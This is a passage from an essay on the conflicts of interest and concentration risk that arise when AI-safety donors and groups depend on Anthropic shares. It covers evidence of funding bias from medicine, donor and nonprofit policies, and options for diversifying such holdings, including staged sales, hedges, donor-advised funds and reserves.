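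A careful donor should also count the money lost to safety work as a cost. In the stress test, $7.2 billion of Anthropic's charitable commitments goes to AI safety over 20 years, so a 20% fall in value would remove $1.44 billion. A donor who cares only about reducing risk should support the rule if it would do more good than $1.44 billion in grants, as a rule that greatly reduced the chance of a catastrophe easily would. But the donor can calculate the loss fairly precisely and can only guess at the benefit, so bias could lead the donor to guess too low.

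### Hoped-for gifts and social ties

A safety group can have a conflict without owning any shares. Suppose a policy group spends $4 million a year and gets half of it from Anthropic employees. If the group helped pass the rule and their gifts fell by 20%, it would lose $400,000, enough to employ two researchers. It could lose more if donors who disliked the campaign stopped giving. The group's director might choose a different campaign without discussing the reason with any donor.

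Groups that check AI companies' work face the same problem. Anthropic's safety policy, updated in February 2026, recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, has acknowledged that employees "could be a major source of donations" to nonprofits that might do the reviewing, Transformer reported. Such a nonprofit might have no formal financial interest in Anthropic, but its income could still depend on the company's share price and its employees' goodwill.

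Social ties can influence people even when no money is involved, and selling shares does not remove them. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that the two were engaged and that Karnofsky shared a house with her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time and had no shares.

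### Tallinn's defense of investing

Jaan Tallinn first invested in AI companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic, hoping to influence them. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, but by 2023 he thought the plan had failed.

In an online discussion in 2025, he gave a different defense of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He argued that Anthropic would have found other investors without him, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He also said that the amount he gives depends on his wealth, and that safety work needs more money if AI advances quickly, which is the argument for mission hedging. He said that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he helped found, had similar policies.

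Tallinn conceded that the criticism was fair if the question is what everyone in his position should do, rather than what effect one investor has. He also admitted that shares in private companies are hard to sell, so his policy "does not work too well" if advanced AI is very close.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round. He did not want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that Anthropic's founders were careful enough. He also wanted to avoid becoming biased in the company's favor.

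Another critic argued that the approval was worth more to Anthropic than the money, because many of its early employees joined when people who worried about AI seemed to endorse the company. The critic also expected that investors who publicly attacked a company would lose access to its later funding rounds. An investor who lobbied for strict rules would be lobbying against their own financial interests, and people at the company might pressure them. Tallinn doubted that Anthropic would have found it harder to raise money without him, but thought the names of safety-minded investors might have helped it recruit.

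Tallinn's record shows that an investor can speak out. In March 2023, after investing in Anthropic, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. But he was already rich and did not need a job or a grant from anyone connected with the company, so he had much less to lose than a young researcher or a nonprofit with three months of reserves.

The argument about endorsement is weaker now that Anthropic is public. Anthropic does not choose who buys its shares on the Nasdaq, and most people would infer little from a purchase. But the financial reason to avoid harming the company applies just as much to someone who bought shares last week.

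### The case for divesting

One commenter on Todd's essay about a crash thought safety donors should sell their AI shares because of the conflict of interest, and compared these donors to climate donors who invest in oil companies. Roth Tran and Hillebrandt had argued that such investments can make sense, but their examples assume that owning the shares does not change what the donor is willing to do.

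Another participant suggested holding the shares in a donor-advised fund, so that the donor could not profit from them. The commenter replied that donors who hope to give away a billion dollars would still want AI companies to succeed, and that they might decide a pause in AI development was unrealistic or could wait until they had sold the shares.

Todd shared the worry about bias but thought that divesting could be extremely expensive. If AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to 50%, a donor who held only AI shares would end up with 10 times as much money as one who held an index fund, and 19 times as much as one who avoided AI shares. Todd doubted that bias could make the money ten times less useful, though he remained uneasy.

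This comparison uses the case most favorable to AI shares and covers only the effects of the donor's money. If a conflict of interest kept influential people from supporting a rule that would have prevented a disaster, more grants might not make up for it. The argument for divesting is therefore strongest for people who advise governments, run grantmaking programs or lead safety groups, and weaker for an employee who gives through someone else's fund and has no say in policy.

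It is also hard to say how much a donor should sell. The commenter accepted index funds as roughly neutral, but another participant pointed out that AI companies make up a large part of the US market. A donor who wanted no stake in these companies' success would have to avoid ordinary index funds or bet against AI shares, and betting against them would give the donor a reason to want the companies to fail.

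### How employees see it

An Anthropic employee who has pledged half of their shares agreed that the pledged money was a source of bias but considered it a minor one. They estimated that even with no shares of their own, they would have 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because other employees with similar views about giving own far more shares in total. The employee did not recall ever thinking about the share price when arguing inside Anthropic for measures that would cost it money. They thought their friends, their colleagues and the wish to keep a respected job influenced them much more.

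If the 99% estimate is right, an employee who sells their shares gains very little independence. Outside researchers who hope Anthropic's employees will fund their field have much the same reason to want the company to succeed, so the bias could affect a large part of the field, including people who have never owned shares in an AI company.

Another participant objected that people do not always know what influences them. *Of Principles and Pens* (Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee, 2001) surveyed 105 trainee doctors about drug companies' promotions. Sixty-one percent said the promotions did not affect their own prescribing, but only 16% believed other doctors were equally unaffected.

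Some employees try to protect themselves by deciding in advance what they would do. One who joined Anthropic in 2021 wrote down events that would lead them to quit, such as a severe violation of the company's safety policy. They also resolved not to count their pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. They have shared only part of the list, so outsiders cannot check whether they keep to it.

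The best-known example of how AI employees behave when their shares are at risk came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, connects the employees' threat to their shares. Investors were preparing to buy some of those shares at a valuation of about $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier that year, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

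The chapter argues that AI companies have protected their boards from ordinary shareholders but not from indispensable employees and suppliers with large stakes. It admits that this account of the OpenAI crisis is speculative. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the board had given them little explanation, so they might have rebelled even without shares.

Owning shares can make a warning more convincing inside a company. An employee who proposes delaying a product can point out that the delay would hurt their own shares as well as their colleagues'. Outside the company, many people suspect that talk of extinction is a way to promote AI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects this suspicion, partly because the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. It also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with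 no company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster.

This is good evidence that the shares did not create the concern about AI, but they could still affect which remedies people prefer. Karnofsky, for example, has argued for encouraging "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down" at AI companies. Critics see this as an example of employees reasoning toward a convenient conclusion. But someone with no shares might give the same advice if they thought a slowdown was politically impossible.

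### Evidence from medicine

Nobody has measured whether holding AI shares changes what safety funders support. Researchers have studied a similar question in medicine for decades, because companies pay for many of the studies of their own products.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers on studies of drugs and medical devices. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely than others to find that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies reached a favorable conclusion, about 67 of 100 company-funded ones would.

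The company-funded studies did about as well as the others on standard quality checks, so the difference may come from choices those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. The company-funded studies also drew conclusions that matched their results less often. A safety group could similarly test a model accurately but describe the results too generously.

Researchers' personal ties also seem to matter. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge, Abraham and colleagues, 2017) covers 195 drug trials. Its figures imply that results were positive in 78% of the trials in which a lead researcher had financial ties to the drug's maker, compared with 52% of the other trials. The association remained after the analysis accounted for who had paid for the trial.

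The gap can be far larger when research threatens a whole industry. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. It found that 94% of reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other reviews.

The effect may be smaller in AI safety than in drug research. A drug company often designs the trial it pays for and controls the data, while donors to a safety group rarely have that much say in its research. Anthropic's many employees also disagree with one another, and some want to fund work that criticizes their employer.

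However, any bias would be harder to find than in drug research, where researchers usually have to register in advance what they will measure and others can repeat the trial. A safety group does not have to register the campaigns it considered and dropped.

Donors' choices could also bias the field without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose ten groups want a pause and ten prefer voluntary testing, and Anthropic's employees mostly fund the second ten. Every group could remain sincere, but in five years most of the field's staff would work for groups that prefer voluntary testing.

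Research on US regulation offers a closer comparison for policy groups. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and colleagues, 2021) studied the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies between 2003 and 2015. Nonprofits were more likely to comment on a rule if their corporate donors had done so. A company's recent grantees also submitted comments more similar to the company's own than other nonprofits did. The donors were companies' foundations, so the findings apply more directly to Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund than to individual employees.

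### What funders and safety groups have done

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, so those shares no longer give them a personal conflict of interest. The nonprofit still has more to give if Anthropic does well, unless it has sold the shares, and outsiders cannot check whether it has.

Many grantmakers disclose personal ties to applicants and, if they have a conflict of interest, recuse themselves and let colleagues decide. This works well when one grantmaker's spouse works for an applicant, but not when AI shares pay for the whole fund, because the colleagues have the same interest. Coefficient's faster approval process also leaves fewer people to notice a bias.

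Some safety groups refuse certain donations. The table shows their policies as Transformer described them in March 2026. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, is one of these groups.

| Group | Money from AI companies | Personal gifts from their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses | Refuses gifts from executives and from people it works with on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell | Refuses money from developers of frontier AI | Refuses gifts from those developers' employees |
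| Epoch AI | Accepts | Not stated |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | Not stated | No published policy |

METR's written policy would let an Anthropic employee with no connection to the group's work donate, but METR said it was usually stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

Even Tarbell's policy does not cover money that arrives through another funder. Longview Philanthropy has donated to Tarbell, so if Anthropic employees gave to one of Longview's funds, some of their money could reach Tarbell. A group that wanted to protect its independence from such money would have to ask every funder where its money came from. It might have to refuse most of the funding available in the field, and so grow more slowly than less careful groups.

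### The November 2026 statement

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A day earlier, a group of scientists, lawyers and safety advocates published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for rules that serve its own interests, and racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning of the dangers.

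The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described the signatories as a rare coalition. There were more than 1,000 by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*. They include Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the theory of "amoral drift", in which market pressure leads companies to abandon their social aims.

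The prospect of Anthropic money has not kept everyone in the field quiet, but many of the signatories had little to lose. In March, Transformer had named PauseAI, Evitable and MIRI as groups that were unlikely to receive much from Anthropic's employees, and leaders of all three signed. A few signatories had ties to Anthropic's competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised it.

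Geoffrey Irving's signature is stronger evidence of independence, because Coefficient, which Moskovitz and Tuna largely fund, approved the $160 million grant to Irving's organization, Resolution. If Coefficient had already committed the money, Irving was risking only later grants, but few people in the field have more to gain from staying on good terms with the field's funders. Two leaders of the Future of Life Institute also signed. Tallinn says the institute has an investment policy like his own.

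Nobody from METR, Redwood Research or Epoch AI is among the roughly 90 people named on the statement's website. This does not show that money influenced them, because evaluators also need companies to give them access to models, and some researchers may think the statement is wrong. A few critical grantees do not rule out a moderate bias either, since 33 out of 100 company-funded studies in the medical example still reached an unfavorable conclusion.

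Funders' refusals are just as hard to interpret. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of not funding the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But Coefficient may simply believe that public protest is a poor use of money, which would also explain the lack of funding.

In March 2026, one critic predicted two changes across the field if the worry about capture is right. Money from Anthropic shares would make up more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding within five years, and groups that call for binding limits on AI development would grow more slowly than the rest. The first prediction is plausible. The stress test's $360 million a year from Anthropic shares, added to about $700 million of work that other funders now pay for, would be 34% of the total. Slow growth among groups that want binding limits would be weaker evidence of capture, since donors without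 AI shares might also prefer other work.

### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

By March 2026, Anthropic had given half of its $40 million to Public First Action, which supports political candidates who favor AI safety laws. This money is the company's, separate from the employees' pledges and the match, so Anthropic's managers decide whether to keep giving. Employees had personally donated $401,250 by March to four candidates who support such laws, about a fiftieth of what the company had given.

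Public First Action has backed Alex Bores, who sponsored a New York law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic, which helps fund Public First Action, is one of those developers, so its money has supported a politician whose law regulates it. But complying costs a company of its size very little, and might be a greater burden for smaller competitors.

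A rule that cut Anthropic's share price by 20% would reduce the company's value by about $280 billion at the listing price. If Anthropic opposed such a rule, Public First Action would have to choose between campaigning for it and keeping Anthropic as a donor, which gave $40 million in a year. The choice might be easier if the rule applied to every AI company. As Alexander notes, AI companies have recently suggested slowing down together, and Anthropic's shares would probably lose less value if its competitors had to slow down too.

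## How can a funder reduce the exposure, and at what cost?

The simplest way to reduce the exposure is to sell AI company shares and put the money into something safer. This also ends the donor's financial interest in the share price. In exchange, the donor gives up gains they might have made and a possible hedge, and sometimes owes tax.

### Selling in stages

Anthropic's lock-ups end gradually. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that staff, former staff and other insiders, excluding the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, worth about $26 billion at the listing price. Another 1.3 billion shares become available in four steps between December 15 and February 2, although many of them probably belong to investors and business partners. About 1.7 billion more follow soon after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. So some employees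 can start to diversify now, even if they have to wait until spring to sell most of their shares.

MarketWatch warned that these releases could push the price down. Investors can see the same schedule, so the price may already reflect the releases. It rose to about $126 in the two weeks after the article appeared. Waiting for a better time to sell is also risky. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes how shares in Cerebras, an AI chipmaker, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs.

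The founders also worry that investors might lose confidence if they saw them selling. One researcher who advises donors asked Claude how the share price would change if holders sold 10% of the company evenly over the six months after the listing. The estimate was a fall of about 8%, though the researcher called this figure unstable. Even a fall twice as large would be a modest loss to accept to avoid a much bigger one, and the founders would face some of that loss whenever they sold.

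Insider trading law also bars employees from trading while they know something important that the company has not published. Most listed companies let their staff trade only in the weeks after quarterly results. A preset sales plan, known as a 10b5-1 plan after the US rule that permits it, lets employees sell despite these limits. The employee chooses the dates, amounts and prices while they have no inside information, and a broker later carries out the sales. Ordinary employees have to wait at least 30 days before the first sale, and directors and executives at least 90.

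In July 2026, Reuters relayed a report that Anthropic was considering making all employees use preset trading plans. The company had not made a final decision. According to 董's Chinese financial report, *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, this would be almost unprecedented at a large company. Only 13% of S&P 100 companies required or encouraged even their directors and executives to trade solely through preset plans.

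The drawback is that employees lose the freedom to choose when and how much to sell, though this may be an advantage for a donor. Someone whose plan sells a tenth of their shares each month will keep selling after the price falls, when many people would hold on and hope for a recovery. If colleagues start their plans at different times, they also avoid all selling in the same week. An employee could adopt a plan like this whatever Anthropic requires.

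### Options, exchange funds and swaps

A funder can limit its losses without selling its shares by buying put options, which give the owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price. Under the standard pricing model, a one-year option to sell a $100 share for $80 costs about $11, assuming a yearly volatility of 60% and an interest rate of 4%. Insuring against a fall of more than 20% would therefore cost about 11% of the holding's value each year.

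A collar avoids that cost. The donor buys the same put and pays for it by selling someone else the right to buy the share at about $153. At the end of the year, the donor has between $80 and about $153 per share. If other safety donors also own AI shares, the gains above $153 would come when the field had plenty of money, so losing them would matter little. But a donor who holds the shares as a hedge against fast AI progress would lose the gains the hedge was meant to provide.

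Most Anthropic employees probably can't use options at the moment. Lock-up agreements usually prohibit hedges as well as sales, and many companies' insider trading policies forbid hedging, at least by executives. US rules will require Anthropic to describe any policy on employee hedging in the proxy statement for its annual meeting. It is safer for employees to assume they need permission until they have read both their lock-up agreement and the company's policy.

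An exchange fund is another way to diversify without selling. Investors who each own a lot of one company's shares pool them, and each gets a stake in the pool. After seven years, they can usually leave with a mix of shares without having paid tax on their original gains. But someone who expects advanced AI within ten years may not want to wait seven, and a pool full of technology shares would still fall in an AI bust. Exchange funds are more useful for an employee's own savings than for pledged shares, since a charity can sell donated shares without paying the tax that these funds postpone.

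Employees who can't sell could also trade with a donor who has cash. Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* gives the example of an employee who wants to give $100,000 to MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. The employee contributes $25,000 of shares, which a 3-to-1 match would bring to $100,000. An outside donor provides the cash immediately and takes over the financial interest in the shares. As of April 2025, Anthropic was not very interested in the idea.

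A swap gets money to charities sooner, but it reduces the field's exposure only if the outside donor would not otherwise have funded AI safety. If both are safety donors, the risk moves from one to the other. An employee and a donor with cash could also make the same trade informally. The donor would fund a grant of the employee's choice now, and the employee would fund one of the donor's choice after the lock-up. Neither could enforce the agreement, and they might disagree about what counts as an equally good grant.

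### Giving the shares to a fund that sells them

Once the lock-up allows it, the best option for most employees is to give shares to a donor-advised fund and have the fund sell them immediately. An employee in California who sold $1 million of shares that had cost almost nothing could owe up to 37% in federal and state tax on the gain, before any deduction. If the employee donates the shares instead, the fund can sell them for $1 million without owing tax.

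The employee should make the gift before agreeing to any sale, or the tax authorities may treat the employee as the seller. The employee should also have owned the shares for more than a year, because the deduction for shares held for a year or less generally cannot exceed their cost. For shares received as pay, that cost is usually their value on the day the employee received them, so the limit matters mainly if the price has risen since.

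A private foundation gives a donor more control than a donor-advised fund but worse tax terms. Donors can deduct gifts of long-held shares only up to 20% of their income each year, compared with 30% for the fund. They can deduct the full value only if the shares trade on a market, so Anthropic's listing made foundations much more attractive to its founders. A foundation that sells the shares also owes a 1.39% tax on its gain.

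Donating the shares reduces the exposure only if the fund is free to sell them. In the 2026 employee share sale, staff also had their donor-advised funds sell $250 million of Anthropic shares, according to the researcher who asked Claude about the price. That account relied partly on private information. Staff would have sold more through the funds, but either Anthropic or the fund provider had capped the amount. So optimism about the company was not the only reason sales were low that spring. An employee who plans to donate now should ask the provider whether it can sell the shares as soon as it receives them, and whether the lock-up would still apply.

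US charity law rarely forces a funder to sell its shares. A private foundation and its insiders, including its main donors, generally may not together own more than 20% of a company's voting shares. The limit does not apply to a foundation that owns 2% or less of the company, and a foundation that receives too many shares as a gift has five years to sell the excess. Since 2006, a similar rule has covered donor-advised funds.

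A rule meant to stop charities from controlling companies limits how much of a company a foundation can own. Each Anthropic founder has pledged about 1.4% of the company's outstanding shares, so seven separate foundations could probably each keep all their shares. A joint foundation would hold about 10%, and the founders' own votes, including the Founder LLC's 50.1%, would probably count toward its limit. It might have to sell most of its shares within five years. Because the rule is aimed at control, it does little to reduce the risk from many small funds owning the same shares. State laws help more, because they generally require charities to diversify unless they have a special reason not to.

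A donor cannot take back money given to a donor-advised fund. One donor who had put a large part of their wealth into such a fund regretted it a year later, after deciding that the best opportunities were not charities. Someone who may want to pay for political campaigns on AI has reason to keep some money outside the fund, even if that means paying more tax.

### Reserves, prepaid grants and promises

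Funders who keep some AI shares can still protect the groups they support by selling a fairly small portion before a crash and holding the proceeds in safe assets such as Treasury bills. In the stress test, a 50% fall in Anthropic's share price cut the yearly safety budget from $660 million to $426 million. A reserve of $468 million, or 6.5% of the $7.2 billion the test assumed for AI safety, would cover that gap for two years, which could give safety groups time to adjust. Covering the gap for two years after an 80% fall would take $756 million, or 10.5%.

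Funders have to build the reserve before a crash, and selling shares to do so will look like a mistake if the price rises. If the shares doubled, donors who had sold $468 million of them would have missed a gain of $468 million. The shares they kept would also have doubled in value, at a time when the field was short of staff and projects.

A funder can also hold safe assets to cover specific promises. A promise of $20 million now and $20 million in each of the next two years requires about $57.7 million today, at an interest rate of 4%. If the funder sets that sum aside, the recipient can hire for three years regardless of the share price. A dollar promise without such a reserve gives much less protection, because a funder whose shares have fallen by 80% may be unable to keep it.

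Paying all three years in advance goes further, since it also protects the group if the funder changes its priorities. A safety group needs only a bank account and competent financial management to accept such a grant. But the funder has little power to stop a failing project once it has paid. A compromise is to put the money in a separate account that pays out each year unless the group misses conditions unrelated to share prices.

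Donors whose wealth has little to do with AI could agree to give less in good years and more after a crash. A donor who normally gives $10 million a year could give $7 million while AI shares are high, keep the other $3 million in Treasury bills, and spend the reserve if the shares halve. The donors should choose the trigger in advance, such as a fall in the three-month average share price, because endowments have tended to hold back spending after losses. The field would receive less money now, when several groups say they could use it.

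Spending the money soon removes the exposure, since finished research does not lose value when Anthropic's shares fall. The cost depends on how quickly a donated dollar declines in value. In an online discussion about early giving, one participant supposed that $1 for a favorite project today was worth $1.70 for the same project in a year. Because the donor might find a better project by then, $1.40 of unrestricted money in a year would be as good as $1 today. That donor would benefit from waiting only if they expected a return of more than 40%.

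### How the Wellcome Trust sold its drug company

When Henry Wellcome died in 1936, he left his drug business to the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research. The business was the trust's only asset for the next half century, according to The Independent's *Charity and company move along diverging routes*. The Independent reported in another article that the trustees grew worried about this concentration in the 1980s. In February 1986, they sold 21% of the shares on the stock market.

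The sale barely diversified the trust. The company did so well afterward that its shares still made up about 95% of the trust's income-producing assets in 1992, according to Wellcome Collection's *The Wellcome Trust International Share Offer Dossier*. An Anthropic employee who sells a fifth of their shares and then stops could end up in the same position.

The Wellcome Trust needed the High Court's permission for a bigger sale. The Pharma Letter's *WELLCOME SELL-OFF SANCTIONED* (1992) reported that the court let the trust sell up to 417 million shares, which would cut its stake from 73.6% to as little as 25%. That summer the trust sold about 288 million shares at £8 each, raising £2.3 billion and keeping roughly 40% of the company. By mid-September it had invested all the proceeds in shares of other large companies, buying while prices were falling.

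The Independent later called the timing "little short of brilliant", because Wellcome's shares dropped as governments pushed for lower drug prices. But in 1995 a rival drug company, Glaxo, took over Wellcome for a little over £10 a share, more than a quarter above the 1992 sale price. British shares in general had risen by about as much since the summer of 1992, so the trust did almost equally well from the shares it sold and the ones it kept.

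The trust gave up very little return to stop depending on one company. The charity, now called Wellcome, says the proceeds gave it financial independence, and it values its portfolio at about £38 billion. It had some advantages over today's AI donors. It intended to exist forever, so it could spread its sales over nine years, and the company paid dividends in the meantime. Delaying the 1992 sale would have left the trust less diversified, but it would not have risked missing the years when its research mattered most.

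### A donor with $100 million in one AI share

In a simple example, a donor's fund holds $100 million of shares in one AI company. Soon after the donor decides how much to sell, the share price either doubles or falls by 80%, with equal probability, and then stays there. The donor wants to make equal grants in each of the next three years. The fund owes no tax, and its cash earns no interest.

| | Sell nothing | Sell half | Sell all |
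|---|---|---|---|
| Total if the price doubles | $200 million | $150 million | $100 million |
| Total if the price falls by 80% | $20 million | $60 million | $100 million |
| Average total | $110 million | $105 million | $100 million |
| Yearly grants if the price doubles | $66.7 million | $50 million | $33.3 million |
| Yearly grants the donor can guarantee | $6.7 million | $20 million | $33.3 million |

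Selling everything reduces the average total by 9% but makes the guaranteed grants five times as large. Selling half triples the guaranteed grants and reduces the average total by less than 5%. These guarantees assume that the share price never falls by more than 80%. If the company failed completely, the donor who had sold nothing would have nothing to give, while the donor who had sold half could still give $16.7 million a year.

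The donor can also decide how many shares to sell based on how much the grantees need. If three groups together need $20 million a year to keep their staff, the donor has to sell at least half the shares. To guarantee $30 million a year, the donor would have to sell 87.5% of them.

### Lewars's advice and the case for keeping some shares

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, argued in 2026 that many of them keep their wealth in one company's shares but give only to charities with the strongest evidence. He recommended safer investments and riskier grants, and accepted that donors who diversify may give less in total if their shares keep rising. He also suggested that donors work out how much they can securely commit over two years, since a group that gets one large gift and no second may be worse off than if it had received none.

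Donors have good reason to treat investment risk and grant risk differently, because a fall in AI shares hurts many safety donors at once, while grants to different groups mostly fail for unrelated reasons. Lewars noted that if 4% of risky grants are big successes, a donor who makes five has an 82% chance of no big success. With 100 grants, that chance is under 2%. Small donors can spread their money across many grants by giving through a fund. Lewars runs such a fund for global health, and disclosed the conflict of interest.

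His suggested split puts about 70% of a donor's giving into well-evidenced charities, 20–30% into funds that take more risk, and up to 10% into direct bets on new projects. It is harder to apply to AI safety, where almost nothing has the kind of evidence that supports malaria nets. One reader asked why a donor should have a low-risk core at all, when they could spread everything across the most promising opportunities. AI safety donors have little choice but to do without one. The advice to diversify wealth does not depend on the split.

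A funder might keep some AI shares because money may do more good if AI advances quickly. In the $100 million example, suppose the donor has a risk aversion of 1 and pays for a whole program alone. If the need for money is the same in both outcomes, the donor should keep 12.5% of the shares, which still guarantees $30 million a year. If the need is twice as great when the price doubles, the donor should keep half. If it is half as great, perhaps because other donors have also become rich, the donor should sell all the shares.

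Some people who advise safety donors would sell most of a donor's Anthropic shares and buy other AI investments, which could still pay off if a rival overtook Anthropic. One participant in that discussion estimated, while Anthropic was still private, that its shares were two to three times as risky as a fund of AI and semiconductor companies. Such a fund would preserve much of the hedge with less risk, although its owner would still have a financial reason to hope for an AI boom.

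A deliberate holding also needs a limit. A donor who decides to keep 10% in AI shares could check the holding once or twice a year and sell any excess. The proceeds could pay for grants immediately or go into the reserve for a downturn.
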